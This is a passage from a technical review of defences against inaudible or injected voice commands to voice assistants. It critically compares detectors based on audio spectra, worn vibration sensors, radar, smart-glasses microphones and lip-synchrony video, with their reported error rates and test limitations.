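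*Learning Normality is Enough* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector called NormDetect. It compresses the spectrum of a recording, finds the most similar patterns in a memory of normal audio, and tries to rebuild the spectrum from those patterns alone. Normal speech comes out almost unchanged. Speech injected by ultrasound contains features that the memory lacks, so the rebuilt spectrum differs more from the original. On 383,320 recordings from 24 devices, the average area under the curve was 99.48%, and the equal error rate was 2.23%. At that error rate, NormDetect would block about three genuine commands a week in a household that gives 20 a day.

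MicGuard covers laser and electromagnetic injection as well as ultrasound. It works in two stages:

1. It looks for a carrier line by comparing each frequency's strength over time with a perfectly flat line. If it finds a close match, it rejects the recording immediately.
2. It divides the remaining spectrograms into small patches and calculates the entropy of each, a measure of how disordered the energy is. A neural network originally trained on photographs turns this map of disorder into a set of features. MicGuard then measures how far those features are from the ones it has stored for normal speech.

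The second stage accounts for most of the system's accuracy. Removing the first stage lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but raised the average processing time on a graphics card from 55 to 91 milliseconds. When the researchers replaced the map of disorder with an ordinary spectrogram, accuracy fell from 99.37% to 76.22%.

The stored features came from 2,438 recordings in LibriSpeech, a public collection of English speech. Liu and colleagues then tested MicGuard on six phones, two tablets, four recorders and four bare microphone sensors, with 333,655 injected recordings and 31,844 genuine ones from 20 people. The average area under the curve was 98.8%, and no device fell below 97% for any type or strength of attack. In a separate comparison of designs, the full system had a false acceptance rate of 0.60% and a false rejection rate of 0.90%.

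### How far the tests support device independence

MicGuard's test is good evidence that a detector can work on devices missing from its training data. The 16 devices ranged from bare sensors to recent phones, and a method that relied on the quirks of one microphone would probably have failed on some of them. The claim that MicGuard needs no prior knowledge of attacks is less well supported. Liu and colleagues trained the detector without attacks, but they chose its measure of disorder by comparing how well three candidates separated normal recordings from injected ones. That preliminary study included several devices that they later used in the main test.

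The scores also don't show whether one threshold suits every device. Suppose genuine recordings score 1 to 2 on one phone and 5 to 6 on another, while injected recordings score 3 to 4 and 7 to 8. Each phone has a perfect area under the curve, but any threshold that accepts all genuine commands on the second phone also accepts every injected command on the first. Averaging the areas across devices would hide this problem. MicGuard's low false acceptance and false rejection rates suggest that a common threshold may work, though the paper doesn't explain how the threshold was chosen. The same uncertainty applies to NormDetect's equal error rate if it was calculated separately for each device.

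The two groups also disagree about what NormDetect needs. Li and colleagues describe a universal model that doesn't rely on samples from specific devices, but Liu and colleagues list it in their comparison of defences as requiring data from the device it protects. Liu and colleagues may be counting any normal audio recorded on such devices, but they don't explain the entry.

MicGuard was tested on a wider range of devices than of conditions, though none of the 16 devices was a smart speaker. The injecting equipment was normally 15 cm from the device and never more than 60 cm away (12 cm for electromagnetic injection). Liu and colleagues argue that a weaker, more distant signal would still look abnormal because it loses its high frequencies. That is plausible, but genuine speech from across a room also loses high frequencies and gains echoes. The paper doesn't give the distance between the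 20 participants and the microphones, so it is unclear whether MicGuard would mistake distant speech for an attack. Noise also made MicGuard less accurate. With other speech playing at 70 dB, the average area under the curve fell to 95.9%, mainly because MicGuard rejected more genuine recordings.

Liu and colleagues describe their test recordings as having 16,000 samples a second, which preserves only frequencies below 8 kHz, so a carrier line at 16 kHz can't appear in them. The first stage may have worked on the original recordings at a higher rate, but they don't say. A device whose software receives only 16,000 samples a second would have to rely on the second stage to detect attacks of this kind.

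MicGuard took 231 milliseconds per recording on a Huawei P40 phone, more than twice the delay that the speech engineers consulted for Void would typically accept. It also doesn't detect replay, which enters the microphone as ordinary sound. Liu and colleagues suggest running a liveness detector after MicGuard. This would add delay and, depending on the detector, might require a microphone array.

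## Checking the voice against the speaker's body

A sensor that measures movement in the speaker's body can reveal a false command that is undetectable from the audio alone. Speaking vibrates the throat, chest and skull and moves the lips and jaw, so the sensor's signal should match the audio during a genuine command. When the command comes from a loudspeaker or a wire, the owner's body is still or moving for some other reason.

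### Matching the two signals

Feng, Fawaz and Shin (2017), in *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants*, describe VAuth, which compares an assistant's audio with vibrations from a small accelerometer (a motion sensor) on the user's skin. It works in four steps:

1. Synchronise. VAuth converts both signals to 8,000 samples a second and aligns them by cross-correlation.
2. Extract the speech. A filter removes slow movements such as walking and breathing. The software finds the stretches in which the body vibrated and silences the audio everywhere else. It also drops any stretch in which the pitch of the two signals differs by more than 25%.
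3. Correlate. For vibrations *a* and audio *m*, the similarity is *r* = max |Σₙ *a*(*n*) · *m*(*n* + *k*)| / √(Σₙ *a*(*n*)² · Σₙ *m*(*n*)²), taken over all shifts *k*. As in EarArray, 1 means that the two signals have the same shape.
4. Apply a threshold. The simplest version accepts the command if *r* is high enough. VAuth uses a support vector machine that examines the whole correlation curve.

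Without the silencing in the second step, a genuine part of a recording could hide an injected part. Suppose the owner speaks for the first half of a recording, then stays quiet while a loudspeaker supplies the second half at the same strength. The first half matches perfectly and the second doesn't match at all, yet *r* is still 1/√2, or 0.71. VAuth removes the second half before it calculates the final score.

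Longer commands should be safer, because each extra speech sound is another chance for a mismatch. Feng and colleagues put a limit on the probability that a command of *n* non-matching sounds passes:

*P* ≤ e^(−2*n*(*t* − μ)²)

Here *t* is the threshold and μ is the average similarity of sounds that don't match. If *t* is 0.3 above μ, the limit falls from 17% for 10 sounds to 0.5% for 30. The formula assumes the sounds are independent, but neighbouring sounds in one voice share pitch and rhythm, so the real improvement is probably slower.

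### VAuth's tests

Feng and colleagues tested VAuth by asking 18 people to speak 30 commands with the accelerometer placed where glasses, earbuds or a necklace would hold it. When they stood still, VAuth accepted more than 97% of genuine commands on average. At 97%, it would reject about four genuine commands a week in a household that gives 20 a day.

The researchers measured VAuth's false acceptance rate of 0.09% by pairing each person's audio for one command with the same person's vibrations for another, not by replaying commands. Thirty commands give 870 pairs, so VAuth made less than one wrong match per person and position on average. It made no wrong matches when the user was silent.

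The necklace worked less well for two participants, who had spoken quietly. Their results improved when they jogged, apparently because they raised their voices. VAuth also worked for one speaker each of Arabic, Chinese and Persian, although its classifier was trained only on one researcher's English speech sounds. It worked less well for a Korean speaker wearing the glasses. Feng and colleagues attribute this to Korean lacking nasal consonants, which vibrate the bridge of the nose. Korean does have nasal consonants, although speakers often weaken them, and one person is too few to show that the language was the cause.

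A contact sensor is useful only if airborne sound doesn't shake it too. In VAuth's tests, white noise at 90 dB had no effect on the accelerometer beyond 30 cm, and quieter noise had none beyond 5 cm. Cotton clothing over the sensor made little difference.

VAuth took 364 milliseconds on average to accept a command, using a remote server. That is more than three times what the speech engineers consulted for Void would typically accept, though Feng and colleagues expected faster software to reduce the delay.

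### A smartwatch near the mouth

VAuth needed a special accelerometer, but *WearID* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2020) used the accelerometers in two ordinary smartwatches. These pick up the voice through the air, at distances of up to about 25 cm, rather than through the vibration of the wrist, so WearID checks that the watch is close to whoever is speaking.

The watches recorded only 100 or 200 motion samples a second. At 200 samples, a sensor can represent frequencies up to 100 Hz, which is barely enough to include the lowest notes of a man's voice. Because the sensor has no filter to remove higher frequencies, they turn up at false, lower ones, as ultrasonic carriers do in some microphones:

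*f*(false) = |*f* − *N* · *f*(sampling)|

where *N* is the whole number that brings the result into the recordable range. A 730 Hz tone appears at |730 − 800| = 70 Hz. Unfortunately, so do tones at 870 and 930 Hz, and nobody can reconstruct the original speech from such a mixture. WearID therefore converts in the other direction. It folds the microphone's spectrum down in the same way, using only sounds between 700 and 3,300 Hz that are louder than 70 dB, and correlates the result with the watch's spectrum.

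Ten people each spoke 20 commands to a smart speaker 1 metre away while holding the watch near their mouth. The results depend heavily on what the watch was doing when a false command arrived:

| Situation, with the better of the two watches | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Watch records only background noise | 0% | 0.2% |
| Watch hears its owner while a stranger speaks to the assistant | 5% | 1.5% to 4.8% |
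| Watch hears its owner while the assistant hears an imitation or recording of the owner | 10% | 6.7% to 8.8% |

The last two tests are severe, because an owner who is away from home is usually not talking into their watch. The first is closer to ordinary use. Still, at the settings in the last row, the assistant would reject more than one genuine command a day and accept a tenth of the false ones. Wang and colleagues' headline figure, 97% detection at a 2% false rejection rate, is better than these detailed results.

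WearID also gave low similarity scores to commands disguised as noise. An ultrasonic sweep played from 25 cm away produced no response in either watch, but the sweep contained no speech.

The 25 cm limit makes the watch less convenient, because the user has to raise it for every protected command. Ordinary conversation is about 60 dB at 1 metre, or roughly 72 dB at 25 cm, which is just above WearID's cut-off. With the arm hanging down, the watch would be too far from the mouth to record anything useful.

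### Echoes from a moving mouth

VoiceGesture doesn't require the user to wear anything. Zhang, Tan and Yang, who also worked on VoiceLive, present it in *Hearing Your Voice is Not Enough* (2017) as a way to avoid making users hold the phone in one exact position. The phone plays a 20 kHz tone while the user speaks. The user's moving lips, jaw and tongue reflect the tone and shift its frequency through the Doppler effect. Speaker-Sonar uses the same effect to find the direction of a whole moving body.

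VoiceGesture uses the audio to find when each speech sound begins and ends. It then compares the frequency shifts during each sound with a profile recorded earlier. Unlike VAuth, it therefore requires enrolment, in which each user repeats every passphrase three times.

The researchers collected 2,100 genuine attempts from 21 people, 1,000 replays and 600 attempts by people who had practised imitating a participant's mouth movements from a video. The equal error rate was 1.26% for the replays and 1.21% for the imitators. It was slightly higher, at 2.24%, with the phone by the ear than with it in front of the mouth.

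Small changes in position still mattered:

| Distance of the phone from its enrolled position | Accuracy | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 99.25% | 1.89% |
| 2 cm | 96.91% | 5.99% |
| 3 cm | 94.05% | 7.38% |

Zhang and colleagues expect users to stay within about 1 cm because people usually try to put the microphone close to their mouth. That seems optimistic for someone who enrolled a month earlier.

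In an extended version, *A Continuous Liveness Detection for Voice Authentication on Smart Devices*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2021) allow any words instead of fixed passphrases, which raises the equal error rate to 3.52%. They state that a high sampling rate lets the system distinguish shifts 1 Hz apart within a 250-millisecond speech sound. But a sound of that length limits the resolution to about 4 Hz, or roughly 3 cm a second of lip movement, however fast it is sampled. Consistent with this, accuracy on the phone fell by less than one percentage point when the sampling rate dropped from 192 to 48 kHz. This resolution leaves little margin, because the average differences between people that the researchers hope to detect are 4 cm a second for the upper lip and 6 cm a second for the jaw.

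The extended version also includes a test at smart-speaker distances. One participant spoke in front of a seven-microphone array while a phone supplied the tone. With a single microphone, accuracy was 90% at 20 cm, 76% at 60 cm and 42% at 1 metre. With beamforming, it stayed above 98% throughout.

This improvement is hard to explain. Moving from 20 cm to 1 metre weakens the returning echo by at least 14 dB, while averaging seven microphones gains only about 8.5 dB over noise that differs from one microphone to the next. The combined signal at 1 metre should therefore be worse than the single microphone's at 20 cm, yet it gave better accuracy. The researchers mention only genuine speech in this test, so the figures may show how often the system accepted one person, not how well it rejected loudspeakers.

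### Wi-Fi and radar

Radio waves can also detect the movements of a person speaking. WiVo (2018) checks Wi-Fi signals for disturbances caused by a moving mouth. VocalPrint (2020) uses millimetre-wave radar to measure the vibration of the throat.

Radar and Wi-Fi observe different parts of the body because their wavelengths differ. If the skin of the throat moves by a hundredth of a millimetre, the path of a reflected wave changes by twice that. This shifts a radar wave with a wavelength of 4 mm by 1.8 degrees of its cycle, but it shifts a 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi wave, whose wavelength is 12.5 cm, by only about 0.06 degrees. A lip that moves 1 cm shifts the Wi-Fi wave by nearly 60 degrees. The difficulty for Wi-Fi is that a walking person or a waving hand also shifts the wave, and reflects much more of the signal than a pair of lips.

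Neither method requires the user to wear anything, but both need equipment around the user. Zhang and colleagues count WiVo among the systems that require extra devices. Even in a home that already has Wi-Fi, the detector needs a receiver's detailed measurements of its radio channel, and ordinary apps can usually read only the signal strength. In *MetaGuardian*, Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) propose a passive cover for microphones instead, and object that millimetre-wave radars are bulky and use too much power for portable devices. Radar parts may shrink, but a sensor that reads the throat will still need a reasonably clear view of it, which it won't have when someone calls out a command with their back to the device.

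### Sensing the loudspeaker's magnet

Chen and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of a loudspeaker instead of signs of a person. Most loudspeakers move their diaphragm with a coil and a permanent magnet, and a phone's magnetometer, the sensor behind its compass, can detect their magnetic field. According to Zhang and colleagues, the user has to speak the passphrase while moving the phone along a set path around the source of the sound.

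Checking for a loudspeaker's magnet works only at very short range. A small magnet's field falls with the cube of the distance, so a field of 100 microtesla at 5 cm drops to 12.5 microtesla at 10 cm and 0.1 microtesla at 50 cm. The Earth's field is between about 25 and 65 microtesla, so a magnetometer in a smart speaker couldn't recognise a television across the room. Magnetic noise near a phone can also make the check reject genuine users.

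A magnetometer reading that shows no magnet is less conclusive than a matching body signal. The match shows that someone was speaking, but with no magnet found, the sound may have come from a person or from a source the sensor missed. The check also doesn't cover every kind of loudspeaker.

### A new test on smart glasses

Smart glasses touch the head and already contain several microphones. For *AuthGlass*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a pair with 14 ordinary microphones around the frame and two bone-conduction microphones, which record vibrations through the nose pads. They recorded 42 people speaking 15 short phrases six times each, which gave 3,780 recordings. To simulate injected commands, they replayed every recording from a loudspeaker in six positions, 25 cm to 1 metre from a mannequin wearing the glasses. They also played the recordings through the mannequin's artificial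 mouth.

The researchers compared their own methods with earlier ones on four tasks:

- distinguishing a live wearer from a type of injection that the detector had met in training
- doing the same for types it had not met
- recognising which participant was speaking
- recognising the participant from phrases not used at enrolment

Methods that match air and bone signals did poorly on the second task. *Eve Said Yes*, by Huang and colleagues (2025), compares the two signals loosely and was right about 50% of the time, the same as chance. BoneAuth (2024), a stricter method, was right around 90% of the time on familiar types of injection but only 75% on new ones. Xu and colleagues explain that sound in the air also shakes the bone-conduction sensor, so a loudspeaker can produce two matching signals by itself. VAuth's designers had measured how close a sound must be to shake their accelerometer,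 but Xu and colleagues didn't retest VAuth, so it isn't clear whether it would have done better.

Xu and colleagues' liveness detector, AuthG-Live, measures how much later and weaker the voice arrives at each microphone than at one in the middle of the frame. It doesn't use the bone-conduction signal. The wearer's mouth is always in nearly the same place, so the delays and differences in strength form a stable pattern. The detector compares each command with the average pattern for genuine speech and rejects it if either differs too much. This is closer to CaField than to VAuth, but the head keeps the microphones in a fixed position, which a hand can't do.

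With all its microphones, AuthG-Live was more than 96% accurate (100% minus the equal error rate) for the six loudspeaker positions, but 76% accurate for the mannequin's mouth. The researchers then searched for a better selection of microphones, and the best seven raised accuracy for the mannequin above 96% too.

The detector is described as needing no examples of injection, and it does learn its pattern from genuine speech alone. But its microphones were chosen by trying the possible combinations on the same kinds of injected recordings. There are 1,716 ways to choose six microphones to go with the central one, and the best of so many would look good partly by luck. The detector also has two thresholds, and a command has to pass both. Each lets 97% of the genuine recordings through, so together they reject between 3% and 6% of them.

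To see how products might perform, Xu and colleagues used only the microphones on their prototype that corresponded to those in two commercial models, and reduced the sampling rate to 16 kHz:

| Injected commands | Layout of Rokid Glasses, 4 microphones | Layout of Ray-Ban Meta, 5 microphones |
|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker at 50 cm or 1 m | above 96% | above 95% |
| Loudspeaker 25 cm in front | about 50% | similar to the greater distances |
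| Mannequin's mouth | about 50% | about 50% |

An attacker is unlikely to use a mannequin, and the results for ordinary loudspeakers are encouraging. The failure at 25 cm with four microphones matters more. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the symmetrical layout, in which sound from straight ahead reaches both sides in the same way.

Bone conduction was more useful for recognising the wearer. With all the sensors, accuracy was over 97%, and it fell by only about one percentage point for phrases not used at enrolment. The four-microphone layout was 97% accurate with the bone-conduction sensors and 94% accurate without them.

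All the injected recordings came from one loudspeaker and one mannequin. The researchers did not test high-quality synthetic speech, several sources playing at once, attackers who adapt to the detector, or injection by ultrasound, light or electromagnetic signals. They recorded the participants in a quiet conference room with no added noise, so they don't know how the glasses would perform in a street. They recorded the mannequin's mouth in a different, soundproofed room, which may have helped some of the detectors that learned from examples. On a small computer, the fastest version took about 1.5 seconds per command.

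### When the sensor is missing

All these checks need a sensor in the right place at the right moment:

| Check | Equipment beyond the assistant | Where it works | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAuth | Accelerometer in glasses, earbuds or a necklace | On the skin, and within Bluetooth range | Not worn: every command fails |
| WearID | Smartwatch | Up to 25 cm from the mouth | Not worn, or arm lowered: commands fail |
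| VoiceGesture | None on a suitable phone | Phone at the ear or mouth | Across the room: the echo is too weak for one microphone |
| WiVo | Wi-Fi devices that report detailed channel data | Where the mouth disturbs their signal | Other movement can mask the mouth |
| VocalPrint | Millimetre-wave radar | In view of the throat | Turned away or out of range: no vibration to match |
| Magnetometer | None on most phones | A few centimetres from the source | Across the room: no useful reading |
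| AuthG-Live | Glasses with several microphones | On the head | Not worn: the sound pattern doesn't fit |

A sensor worn on the body moves with the user, so the distance to the assistant matters little. A person wearing VAuth's earbuds can speak from the far side of a room as long as the assistant hears them. Distance matters more for a phone, because its sensors stay wherever the owner put it down.

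A device must also handle commands that arrive without a body signal. Blocking them shuts out guests and anyone whose earbuds are charging, but accepting them lets a loudspeaker control the device in an empty house, when the check is most useful. WearID's designers avoid the problem by assuming that users always wear their watch. Feng and colleagues suggest requiring a match only for sensitive commands, so that anyone could still ask about the weather. Xu and colleagues would fall back on a password on the user's phone.

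### People already wear these devices

The usual reply is that nobody would have to buy a special sensor, because earbuds, watches and smart glasses are now common. Feng and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2017 and supported it with a survey of 952 voice assistant users. After reading about possible attacks, 70% were willing to wear at least one form of VAuth. Earbuds were the most popular at 48%, and people generally preferred what they already wore.

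The user must wear the device, and the detector must also have access to its data. VAuth works with 8,000 vibration samples a second. According to Wang and colleagues, the accelerometers in their watches could deliver up to 4,000, but the manufacturers limited them to 200 to save power. Removing that limit would help WearID but still give VAuth only half the samples it uses. AuthG-Live needs separate, synchronised channels from the glasses' microphones, which the prototype was built to provide.

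The comparison also needs the assistant's audio. Ning and colleagues list Amazon's Echo, Apple's HomePod and speakers from Xiaomi and Huawei as closed to outside software that would read it. Even on an Android phone, Feng and colleagues had to intercept the system's recording function to copy the audio Google's assistant received and to block its commands until the match was complete. The two devices also need a secure link and roughly the same clock. Timing is a smaller obstacle than permission to read the sensors, since WearID's lag over Wi-Fi was usually under 40 milliseconds, which its software could correct by shifting one signal.

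## Checking the voice against video

A camera can film a speaker's mouth from a distance, without the user wearing a sensor or holding a phone close. As in VAuth, a movement of the body should match the sound. But while an accelerometer on the skin records a waveform that resembles the audio, a camera takes perhaps 25 pictures a second, far too few to capture the vibration of a voice. Software therefore has to learn which mouth movements go with which sounds.

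### Measuring lip synchrony

SyncNet, which Chung and Zisserman presented in *Out of time* (2016), is still a common benchmark for this task. It has two neural networks, one for video and one for audio. The first takes 0.2 seconds of video as five greyscale images of the mouth, and the second takes 0.2 seconds of audio as 13 numbers describing the spectrum at each of 20 moments. Each network turns its input into a list of 256 numbers, and the distance *d* between the two lists should be small when the lips and the sound match.

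The training needed no labels. Chung and Zisserman collected about 600 hours of BBC broadcasts, mostly news, and made false pairs by shifting the sound by up to two seconds. The sound still came from the same clip, so the networks couldn't succeed by learning whose voice went with whose face. Training minimised the average of

*y* · *d*² + (1 − *y*) · max(*m* − *d*, 0)²

where *y* is 1 for a true pair and 0 for a false one, and *m* is a chosen margin. With a margin of 5, a true pair at distance 2 costs 4 points, and so does a false pair at distance 3. A false pair at distance 6 costs nothing, because it is already far enough apart.

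To check a recording, the software works through four steps:

1. It takes one window of video and calculates its distance from every window of audio up to a second earlier or later.
2. It repeats this for other windows and averages the distances at each offset.
3. The offset with the smallest average distance is the estimated delay between picture and sound.
4. The median distance minus the smallest one is the confidence score.

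If the distance is about 13 at most offsets but drops to 6 at one, the confidence is 7, close to the values in Chung and Zisserman's examples of matching speech. If the person in view is silent, the distance might stay between 12 and 13 at every offset, which gives a confidence below 1.

In 81% of cases, the offset from a single window was accurate enough that a viewer wouldn't notice the error. Averaging over a clip raised this to more than 99%. Viewers typically notice when the sound is more than 125 milliseconds late or 45 milliseconds early.

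Longer recordings also made SyncNet more accurate when the researchers used it to identify the speaker among several faces. For five people, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 83% to 98% when they averaged over 10 frames to at least 99.8% over 100 frames. At 25 frames a second, 10 frames last 0.4 seconds and 100 frames last 4 seconds, and the length of many spoken commands is between the two.

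### Accuracy in 2026

*PVSync* (Stephen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a new detector of the same name with SyncNet and others on 3,698 clips, mostly from uncontrolled recordings. Given 12 frames, or about half a second, PVSync found the offset between audio and video to within one frame in 92.7% of clips, against 80.0% for SyncNet. Random guessing among the 31 allowed offsets would succeed about 10% of the time. Four recent detectors all exceed 99% on an older set of television clips when given slightly more frames, so those clips no longer show which is better.

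The 92.7% figure doesn't measure security, mainly because every clip had its own sound, so the test doesn't show how often PVSync would accept somebody else's voice. The researchers also took the correct offsets from SyncNet's analysis of whole clips, so the figure partly measures agreement with SyncNet.

A mouth can move at the right moments but make the wrong shapes, so PVSync also checks individual speech sounds, for example whether the lips close for a "p". In a test on clean, frontal footage, it distinguished matching mouth shapes from mismatched ones with an area under the curve of 91%. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of matching pairs, it caught 73% of the mismatches. It identified "p", "b" and "m" from the lips 98% of the time, but the group that includes "k" and "g" only 33% of the time, because the tongue makes those sounds out of sight. A short command with few lip sounds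 therefore provides little evidence for this check.

### Is someone speaking, and are they saying this?

Video can answer two different questions: whether anyone in view is speaking, and whether these lips produced this sound. Roth, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *AVA-ActiveSpeaker*, kept them apart when they labelled 38.5 hours of faces, marking whether each person was speaking and, separately, whether the speech was audible. The distinction matters for injection:

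| What the camera sees when a false command arrives | Is anyone in view speaking? | Did these lips produce this sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| The owner, with a still mouth | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| The owner, talking to someone else | Misses it | Should expose it |
| The owner, chewing or laughing | May miss it | Should expose it |
| A television showing someone who speaks the command | Misses it | Misses it |
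| A visitor who speaks the command | Misses it | Misses it |

As with other second signals, how the voice is injected shouldn't matter, as long as the software compares the speaker's lip movements with the audio the assistant actually received. For the cases in the last two rows, the software must also check whose face it is.

Active speaker detection is meant to identify which visible face is producing the speech. Wang and Van hamme (2026) report in *ROAM-ASD* that earlier models fail when a visible person moves their lips slightly while someone off-screen is talking. An owner eating breakfast while a hidden loudspeaker plays a command would look much the same. Wang and Van hamme's detector adds a close-up of the mouth to the image of the whole face.

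ROAM-ASD scored 96.5% on film clips and 87.9% on UniTalk, a harder set with crowds and background noise. These scores are mean average precision, which reaches 100% when the detector ranks every speaking moment above every silent one, and they can't be converted into a false acceptance rate. They also don't carry over fully to new kinds of video. The detector scored 82.6% on UniTalk after training on the film clips alone.

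### The tests closest to a voice assistant

No published experiment seems to have used lip synchrony to reject commands injected into a voice assistant. The nearest evidence comes from phone login, attacks on speech recognisers and a Google product with a different purpose.

*Text-Dependent Audiovisual Synchrony Detection for Spoofing Detection in Mobile Person Recognition* (Aides and Aronowitz, 2016) tested synchrony as a liveness check on an iPhone and an iPad. The method starts with an earlier recording of the user speaking the same passphrase. It works out how to stretch that recording's audio to fit the new audio, then does the same for the lip movements, without ever comparing lips with sound directly. If the user lingers on the word "voice", both should stretch there. The score is how much worse the lip movements match when they are stretched like the audio instead of by their own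 best fit.

The researchers recorded 41 people speaking two passphrases and reported these equal error rates:

| False recording | One enrolment clip | Three enrolment clips |
|---|---|---|
| The right audio with a moving photograph of the user | 1.55% | 0.75% |
| The right audio with video of the user speaking another phrase | 4.6% | 2.7% |

The second row resembles a false command arriving while the owner is talking, which a simple check for speech would miss. But the participants held the device at arm's length. The method also needs an earlier recording of the same words, so it suits a passphrase better than the open-ended requests people make to an assistant.

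*Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Ma, Petridis and Pantic, 2019) used SyncNet's confidence score to detect small changes to sound and video that made a speech recogniser misread the words. The area under the curve ranged from 74% to 99%, and subtler changes were harder to detect. Most voice injection should be easier to catch, because the false command is a different recording rather than a slightly altered version of what the person in view is saying. However, the changes were designed to mislead the recogniser, not SyncNet.

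Google's Nest Hub Max, a smart display with a camera, has had a related check since 2022. *Look and Talk* (Nguyen and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes the feature, which lets people talk to the assistant without first saying "Hey Google". The display checks that an enrolled user is nearby and looking at the screen. A small neural network then uses five video frames and half a second of audio to detect whether that person is speaking. The feature also compares the voice with the enrolled user's and checks whether the words were meant for the assistant.

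This shows that a consumer device can check speech against video in real time. It doesn't measure protection against injection, because the feature adds a convenient way to start a request and the spoken wake phrase still works. Nguyen and Chaudhuri give no error rates for false commands. Google warns on its help page that the display may not be able to tell a user from a photograph of their face.

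Homes are also a difficult setting for these models. Nguyen and Chaudhuri mention backlighting, echoes and a camera angled up at people from a countertop, whereas research videos usually show faces from the front. Chuang, Johnson and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Scale Self-Supervised Pretraining for Active Speaker Detection* that pretraining on 125,000 hours of unlabelled YouTube video improved mean average precision by 23% on a difficult set recorded with Google Nest devices. The size of the gain suggests that the smaller labelled sets were not enough to train the models well.

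### Commands that don't fit the scene

*Trustworthy Sensor Fusion against Inaudible Command Attacks in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Guan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that uses two front cameras to check whether a spoken command makes sense on the road ahead. It is meant to keep an attacker from halting a car on a motorway with an ultrasonic "stop" command.

No public data combined driving scenes with spoken commands, so the researchers made 4,000 pairs. The pictures came from Audi's A2D2 driving recordings and the words "go" and "stop" from Google's Speech Commands collection. They chose the pictures by the car's speed, with people helping to select suitable pairs:

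| Command | Speed when the pictures were taken | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 km/h | Refuse |
| Go | 5–10 km/h | Accept |
| Stop | 15–20 km/h | Accept |
| Stop | 25 km/h or more | Refuse |

The detector received the sound and the two pictures, but not the speed. One version merged the features of sound and pictures before making a decision and was 92.25% accurate. Another made separate decisions and then combined them, and was 92.00% accurate. The second version's confidence scores matched its accuracy more closely, with an average gap of 3.01 percentage points, compared with 6.21 for the first.

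The detector was wrong about once in every 13 decisions, which is a lot for a system that controls a car. The true error rate may be higher, because many frames in a driving video are nearly identical and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers kept frames next to those used in training out of the test data. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that real camera images would differ from the training data and that bad weather would blur them.

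The experiment also used only ordinary recordings, with no injected commands, and the researchers count it as an advantage that their method needs no ultrasonic examples. They measured whether a command fits the scene, not whether a person spoke it. An injected "stop" at 18 km/h would pass because it is plausible. Under the same labels, the system would refuse a driver who shouts "stop" at 50 km/h because a child has run into the road. The check could still limit the damage from some false commands.

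### What the camera has to see

Lip-synchrony checks fail if the camera can't see the lips. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026), which presents a detector of forged lip movements, reports failures when people keep looking down or when hands, hair or a microphone cover the face for long periods. Every detector in its comparison had the same problem. *VocalEyes* (2026) notes that lighting and head angle can also cause problems for the simpler lip-tracking methods, and that many of the more robust methods need more computing power than a mobile device can sustain.

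A camera captures less detail of a speaker's mouth from farther away. With a camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view, a mouth 5 cm wide covers about 48 pixels at 1 metre and 16 at 3 metres. SyncNet uses images of the mouth region that are 111 pixels wide, and PVSync uses images 88 pixels wide. Google limits Look and Talk to 1.5 metres, but people often speak to a smart speaker from across the room or from the next room.

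Timing is a smaller problem. According to *Bootstrapping Audiovisual Speech Recognition in Zero-AV-Resource Scenarios* (2026), mouth movements have been reported to start about 100 to 300 milliseconds before the sound. The search over offsets allows for this lead and for a fixed delay in the camera. Drift between separate devices is harder to correct. If the clocks of a security camera and a smart speaker differ by 50 parts per million, they move apart by 180 milliseconds in an hour, which is more than four frames. Accepting a wider range of offsets would tolerate the drift but make unrelated speech more likely to match by chance.

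The camera also has to be on, and many people don't want one watching their kitchen or bedroom. Look and Talk watches for a face before anyone speaks. Google says the display processes this video itself and doesn't send it to the company's servers, and users can switch the feature off. That addresses part of the privacy concern, but a household that switches off or covers the camera loses any protection based on it.

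### When the face is artificial

Aides and Aronowitz found synchrony appealing because faking a face and a voice together was much harder than faking either alone. That argument has weakened. Stephen and colleagues asked 180 people to rate clips from 13 systems that generate talking faces, and five of them averaged more than 4 out of 5 for how well the mouth matched the speech. In a separate test, most raters accepted the match in 350 of 400 half-second pieces of generated video.

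PVSync's scores largely agreed with those human rankings, so it measures a generator's quality well. It is a poor test of whether a face is real, because better generators leave fewer synchrony errors to detect.

How much protection a video check gives depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who aims a laser at a smart display through a window supplies only the sound, and the camera still shows the real room. In a remote login, the attacker may supply the whole video. A television in the camera's view is an intermediate case, and it needs no artificial face because an ordinary broadcast already has matching lips and sound. Google disables Look and Talk while the display itself is playing media, but that doesn't cover a separate television.

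*Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* looks instead for inconsistencies between lip and head movements. This signal becomes weak when the speaker's head hardly moves, as it might during a three-word command.

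## Accuracy with new users, rooms and microphones

CaField, ArrayID and VoShield each scored more than 98% on recordings made by their own designers. On ReMASC, a public set of recordings from another group, the best of the array-based detectors discussed below has an average equal error rate of 10%. The rate rises to between 14% and 24% in kinds of places missing from the detector's training data.

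Much of this gap comes from random splits, which usually put the same people, rooms and loudspeakers in both the training and test data. ArrayID's accuracy fell from 99.84% to 92.97% when it was tested on new users. In a buyer's home, the room and the attacker's loudspeaker are new as well as the voices, and so are the microphones if the manufacturer reuses a detector from an earlier model.

### What ReMASC contains

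Gong, Yang and colleagues (2019) created *ReMASC* to record commands in more realistic conditions than earlier public datasets. Fifty people read from a list of 132 commands at distances of 0.5 to 6 metres. Three took part more than once, so there are 55 sets of recordings, which later papers often report as 55 speakers.

Like ArrayID's designers, the researchers recorded on development kits instead of commercial smart speakers. They mounted four kits, with 2, 4, 6 and 7 microphones, on one stand and recorded with them simultaneously in four environments:

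| Environment | Conditions | Sets of recordings | Genuine | Replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student plaza | Chatter, traffic and wind | 12 | 960 | 6,900 |
| Quiet study room | 18 combinations of device and speaker position | 23 | 2,760 | 23,104 |
| Lounge | Music and television, fixed positions | 10 | 1,600 | 7,824 |
| Minivan | Parked, or moving at up to 40 miles an hour | 10 | 3,920 | 7,644 |
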